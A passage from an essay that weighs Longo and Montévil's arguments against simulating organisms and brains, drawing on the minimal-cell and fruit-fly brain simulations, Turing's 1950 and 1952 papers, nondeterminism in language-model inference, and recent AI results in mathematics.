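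A modeller could instead give up on simulating evolution and try to simulate one organism completely. The best candidate is JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reduced to 493 genes, close to the fewest it needs to grow and divide normally. Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has been building a simulation of it for years. In 2022 the group could follow a full cell cycle only by treating the cell's contents as well mixed. The latest version, described in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (first posted in 2025), tracks the cell in space as well as time through a cycle of about 100 minutes, as it copies its DNA and divides in two.

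The group gave the simulation the genome, the network of chemical reactions and their rates, and measured quantities of the cell's molecules. They also used fluorescence images of real cells to constrain how the simulated cell grows. The simulation then reproduced the measured doubling time, the lifetimes of messenger RNA (the working copies of genes), the numbers of proteins and ribosomes, and the ratio between DNA copies at the start and end points of replication. The replication ratio is a stronger test than the protein numbers, because it depends on metabolism supplying the building blocks of DNA at the right rate. The simulated cell starts with realistic numbers of proteins, so agreement there mainly shows that it doubles them on time.

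Because the reactions involve chance, every simulated cell is different, and so are its two daughters. Variation between individuals therefore doesn't prevent simulation, and a fixed list of molecules and reactions is evidently enough to simulate one generation of a very simple organism. This counts against reading Longo and Montévil as saying that living things can't be simulated at all, but it is consistent with their view that biological regularities hold for a time.

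The simulation has no mutations, so its genes and reactions stay on the original list, whereas those of real minimal cells can change. In 2023 Jay Lennon's group at Indiana University reported that a strain nearly identical to the simulated one evolved for 2,000 generations and regained all the fitness it had lost when researchers removed genes from it. To simulate that process, a model would have to compute what each altered protein does, including reactions that its builders had not entered. No one has shown that this is impossible, but it is a different task from reproducing one cell cycle.

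### Models without a theory behind them

Montévil later shifted the emphasis from phase spaces to the lack of an established theory. In *Computational empiricism* (2021), Montévil argues that a model of the Earth and Moon gets its meaning from Newtonian mechanics and from general results such as Noether's theorem. Because physics already had an established theory, a small change to a model could have major consequences. Max Planck assumed, as a formal device, that energy comes in packets, which contradicted classical physics and led to quantum mechanics. Where there is no established theory, modellers choose principles to suit the one phenomenon they are studying. Their models then contradict one another, and no one has to resolve the conflict.

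Nersessian and Macleod make nearly the same distinction without relying on Longo and Montévil's account of symmetry. They class both agent-based work and systems biology, which models the interactions between the many parts of a cell or organism, as simulation without an overarching theory. The absence of a governing theory is therefore the better-supported part of Longo and Montévil's case, since one can accept it without believing that symmetries constitute objects or that organisms are permanently critical.

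Modelling practice fits this description. *From reductionism to realism* (2025) notes that researchers usually study agent-based models by running them exhaustively and calibrating them to data, and considers this change of attitude reasonable because small, elegant models have had little success in biology. In Montévil's view, a model's features remain arbitrary even when it fits the data well. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because calibration can make a model accurate for conditions like those in the data. Montévil's objection matters most when someone uses the model outside those conditions, without a theory to determine which features to keep.

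In *Interview with Giuseppe Longo*, Longo also argues that misapplying the language of computer programs to living things has limited cancer research. He sides with the biologists Carlos Sonnenschein and Ana Soto, who study cancer through the relations between tissue, organism and ecosystem. Cancer research will have to establish whether their approach is right. A simulation could include all of these levels, but only if the modeller already knew which relations between them to represent.

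## Cognitive systems: the imitation game and the simulated brain

A brain is a physical system and part of an organism, so both previous arguments bear on it. Longo takes a different approach, using a distinction between modelling a process and imitating it that he finds in two papers Alan Turing published in 1950 and 1952.

### Turing's two papers

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions, and an interrogator tries to work out which is the woman. Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place. The interrogator sees nothing of the players except strings of characters.

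Turing describes the computer as a discrete-state machine whose future states one can always predict from its initial state and inputs. He says the universe as a whole is different, because moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre could decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Longo and Lassègue (2020), in *Actualité de Turing*, point out that this example predates the "butterfly effect" by more than a decade and propose the name "electron effect". Turing says the brain is like the universe in this respect: "The nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine." His reason is that a small error in the information about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it.

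Yet Turing thought the game would hide this difference. His example is the differential analyser, a machine that solved equations with continuously turning parts and so gave slightly inexact answers. A digital computer asked for the value of π could copy this inexactness by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06.

Longo finds one mathematical mistake in Turing's 1950 paper, the claim that even roughly accurate knowledge of the machine's state gives roughly accurate knowledge of its later states. This claim is false for a program that computes a chaotic rule such as the logistic map, where a small error in the starting value soon makes the forecast wrong. The machine is predictable because its state is a string of digits that one can know exactly.

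*The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952) is about how an even tissue can develop stripes or spots. Turing's answer is that chemicals react with one another and spread. Here is an example with easy numbers. Let x and y be the amounts by which two chemicals exceed their balanced levels, with

dx/dt = x − 2y,  dy/dt = 2x − 3y.

Any excess dies away in a well-stirred dish, but in a tissue where y spreads more than nine times as fast as x, ripples of certain wavelengths grow. A local surplus of x produces more of both chemicals. Although y suppresses x, much of it spreads into the surroundings, so the peak survives while x falls on either side. This is symmetry breaking, because the equations are the same everywhere in the tissue but produce stripes. Fluctuations too small to measure determine where the stripes form.

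Longo (2012), in *L'informatique aux interfaces des savoirs*, draws the contrast most clearly. Turing's 1952 equations are a model. They represent possible causes of the pattern and could turn out to be wrong. His 1950 machine produces an imitation, which is meant only to be indistinguishable from a person through a given interface, regardless of how the machine works. Model and imitation differ in purpose, not in whether they are continuous or digital. Turing used the Manchester University computer to work out an example for the 1952 paper.

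### The restart and the random numbers

In Longo's version of the imitation game, an unstable physical system replaces the human, and the interrogator reads measurements of both players from a screen. The interrogator can identify the computer by asking for a rerun from the same values, as in the comparison with the double pendulum.

The programmer can respond with Turing's trick and add random numbers, so that no two runs are alike. Longo accepts that the machine can then successfully imitate some systems, such as dice and lottery draws. These obey deterministic laws, but they are so unstable that no known method can tell a record of their results from a random sequence. In Longo's view, however, the programmer has given up modelling for imitation, because the program no longer contains the laws that govern the physical system.

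Other systems are only moderately unstable, and a good mathematician can sometimes reconstruct their laws from a record of measurements. A purely random sequence would fail that inspection. The programmer's best plan is therefore to have the computer solve the correct equations and, on the second round, add small random changes to the starting values or to each step. Longo concedes that this might win, and so chooses a system that is harder to imitate, a turbulent fluid, which contains whirlpools that hold together much longer than statistical theories predict. A random change in mid-calculation may break a whirlpool that should have survived, and Longo expects an expert to notice, as one would notice a pebble thrown into the water. Longo bases this conjecture on past experience with numerical methods and reports no trial of it.

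The conjecture is the weakest step. If the programmer uses random numbers to change only the starting values, and by less than any instrument could detect, the second run is still an ordinary solution of the same equations, as far as the numerical method is accurate. If a whirlpool breaks in that run, the equations allow it to break. The programmer is also still modelling, because the program still contains the laws and the random numbers represent the small variations in how an experimenter sets up each trial. Random numbers replace a model only when they produce the answer itself, as in Turing's example of π.

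### Replies in *Intellectica*

The journal *Intellectica* published Longo's paper with four commentaries, which Longo (2002) answers in the same issue in *Réponse : continu vs. discret mathématiques et régimes de causalité*.

Daniel Kayser objected that a sufficiently complex program is unpredictable too, because nobody can read all its code. Longo replies that this is a practical difficulty, whereas astronomers who prove that Pluto's position a million years from now is unpredictable show more than that the calculation is long. Kayser also doubted the physical reality of continuous quantities such as π. Longo agrees, and says that continuous and discrete mathematics are both ways of organising phenomena and that neither coincides with reality.

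Jacques Pitrat, a French pioneer of artificial intelligence, raised the more damaging objection that many real programs do not repeat their behavior. They interact with changing surroundings, their parts run asynchronously, and some faults appear only occasionally. A programmer can also connect a source of physical noise, such as a vacuum tube. Longo grants all this in practice, but argues that in the theory of programs repeatability is the goal and such events are accidents, whereas unpredictability is part of the theory of unstable physical systems. He calls a computer with a physical noise source a different machine, partly a quantum one.

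This answer protects the argument by limiting it to Turing's theoretical machine. Many current processors contain a circuit that generates random bits from thermal noise, so Longo's reclassification would apply to a large share of today's computers.

Longo also attributes the premise about the brain to Turing. He takes no position on which mathematics best suits the brain, which he regards as far more complex than any system physicists describe at a single level. The 2002 argument therefore shows how a discrete machine differs from an unstable continuous system, but it applies to the brain only if the brain is such a system in the relevant respects.

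In the same reply, Longo uses the word "imitation" more broadly. He says that a computer generally gives only an imitation even when it solves a model's equations, because rounding disturbs each step and the machine has exact access to its data. In this sense a weather forecast is an imitation, even though its programmers put in the physics of the atmosphere. The narrower sense, in which the programmer does not try to capture causes, is more useful because it distinguishes the forecast from the random guesses at π.

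### Language models that do not repeat themselves

In a footnote to the 2002 paper, Longo applies the restart to people. He imagines asking a person and a machine a thousand questions, each needing a few lines of answer, and asking them again the next day. He expects the person's answers to differ but keep a continuity of meaning. A machine that varied its answers at random would be attempting a swindle, he writes, and it would be noticeable that its answers did not keep to a meaning.

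A large language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program usually picks among the likely ones at random. Longo argues in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations* that the companies added this randomness to make the machine look creative. Without it, the same question would get the same answer, letter for letter, as long as the data stayed the same.

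In practice it often does not. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They switched off random sampling, so that the model always chose the most probable token, and sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

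The cause is rounding combined with the behaviour of other users. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the program adds numbers. As with 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3, a different grouping can change the last digit of the sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one is chosen, which affects the rest of the answer. The team rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. However, the new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in one test.

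Longo's statement is therefore wrong about ordinary language-model services, but the experiment supports the principle behind it, since the answers varied only when the order of operations did. Longo's 2012 article describes the cause well. He wrote that computer networks contain real chance, and gave the example of whether the number of people connected to Skype at a given moment is odd or even. The load on a server varies by the same sort of chance.

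An interrogator who restarts a language model today thus cannot count on catching it by exact repetition. With sampling switched on, the model usually gives the kind of answer Longo expected from the human, worded differently but with much the same meaning. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's game with judges who held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a particular kind of person, for the human 73% of the time. These conversations were much shorter than the thousand questions over two days in Longo's footnote, so that test remains open, but the interrogator would have to find any difference in the content of the answers.

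### A simulated fly brain

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues tried to copy the workings of a brain, which language models are not meant to do. They simulated more than 125,000 neurons with about 50 million connections, using a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain that other researchers had traced from electron-microscope images.

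The simulated neurons are very crude. Each has a voltage that rises or falls when signals arrive and otherwise leaks back to its resting level. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. All the neurons have the same threshold and leakage rate. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted chemical transmitter determines whether the signal excites or inhibits. The team left out the shapes of the neurons, direct electrical connections between them, hormones, and the background activity of a resting brain. The simulation runs in steps of a tenth of a millisecond.

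The team then switched on the simulated neurons that sense sugar and recorded which others fired, including those that extend the fly's mouthparts. They did the same for water, bitter tastes and touch on the antennae. To check the results, they used light to activate or silence the corresponding neurons in living flies. About nine in ten of the predictions they could test agreed with experiments.

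The result is awkward for Longo, even though this is in some ways an easy case for a digital machine, since the firing of a neuron is itself nearly discrete and feeding and grooming are simple behaviours. Longo writes in *The dialectic between nature and culture* that causality disappears when one describes the world with discrete mathematics. Yet here a discrete simulation correctly predicted what would happen when experimenters intervened, which is the usual test of a causal claim. The simulation is also a model in Turing's sense, since its wiring could have turned out to be wrong or insufficient.

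The simulation's exact repeatability did not undermine its predictions either. The simulated sensory neurons fire at random times, and restarting the random-number generator from the same seed would reproduce every spike, which no fly could do. But the predictions concerned which neurons respond and how strongly, and the team averaged the activity over repeated runs.

Felix Wang and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories later put the fly's wiring diagram, with 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, whose circuits exchange spikes much as neurons do. They report in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) that the simulation ran orders of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware. This is progress in engineering, but it adds little to what we know about how closely the simulation resembles a fly. No one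 has yet shown that such a simulation can learn or change as a fly does over its life.

### What Longo concludes about AI

In *L'empire numérique* (2025), Longo and the philosopher Jean Lassègue trace the computer back to the Greek alphabet, which allowed people to read and copy signs mechanically without understanding them. Longo's example is the rule "aa → ab", which turns "aacd" into "abcd". Applying it requires only matching and replacing letters. He argues that all digital computing, including current AI, consists of such rewriting, and that it is a mistake to conclude that minds or organisms are code as well.

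The essay on language models is a chapter in *Penser l'intelligence artificielle*, edited by Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux (2026). Longo compares a model's output to a hurricane, whose shape is new and unpredictable but not creative. People wrote the sentences in the training data at particular moments and for particular reasons, but the mathematics treats those sentences as generic points in a network. The results then tend towards an average, a mechanised common sense. Longo contrasts this with a jazz singer who risks a new variation in front of an audience, and with an astronomer who first pictures the planets as seen from the Sun. He traces what they do to a body acting in space and to a history. He also warns that the belief that machines will replace people helps employers to lower wages and makes study seem pointless, whereas machines that assist people can raise their skills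 and pay.

The discussion combines two claims, that a digital system does not model a brain and that it cannot match what a brain achieves. The argument from symmetry supports a limited version of the first. A program that can repeat exactly is a different theoretical object from an unstable continuous system, even if it predicts some of that system's behaviour well, as the fly simulation does. The argument does not support the second claim, because two systems with different symmetries can produce equally good answers, and being able to restart a machine does not limit how good its first answer can be. Longo partly accepted this in 2002, when he agreed with Pitrat that programmers should build programs that do their own tasks well, without the handicaps of human behaviour.

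Longo needs other premises, about meaning, bodies and invention, to support the second claim, and he derives specific limits that can be checked. Longo (2025), in *The Systemic Unity in Mathematics and Science*, says that a Go program stops working if the board shrinks from 19 lines to 17. This was true of some programs, but by 2019 David Wu's KataGo had trained a single network on boards from 9 to 19 lines. Longo also says that AI lacks the plasticity of an animal brain, which can reorganise itself so that one sense takes over from another. Most language models do lack this plasticity, since their weights stay fixed during use, but we cannot infer from this which tasks they will fail.

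*Learnability can be undecidable* (Ben-David and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning problem whose solvability can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Longo infers that no uniform method can find the best solutions that AI relies on. But the undecidability arises because the problem ranges over the continuum. The same problem is solvable for a countable set, such as all the strings of digits a computer could ever store, so it is odd to count the theorem against discrete machines.

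Longo makes his strongest claims about mathematics. He writes that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, because these need longer chains of connections than the programming methods allow, and that every new proof requires new concepts. The first claim is out of date, since language models now routinely write such proofs. The error comes partly from Longo's picture of a model searching through a network of existing phrases. A modern model computes each token from learned weights that represent the same word differently in different contexts. Developers also train models on problems by rewarding correct answers, however unusual the route to them.

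Results from 2026 count heavily against the idea of a mechanised average. In October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Specialists had widely believed that bound to be the best possible, according to David Harvey's note on the algorithm (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks,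 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Alpöge, by his own account, guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Longo recommends this kind of cooperation between people and machines, and one could credit some of the new ideas to Alpöge. But if a deep proof always needs new concepts, it is hard to maintain that a discrete-state machine can contribute none of them.
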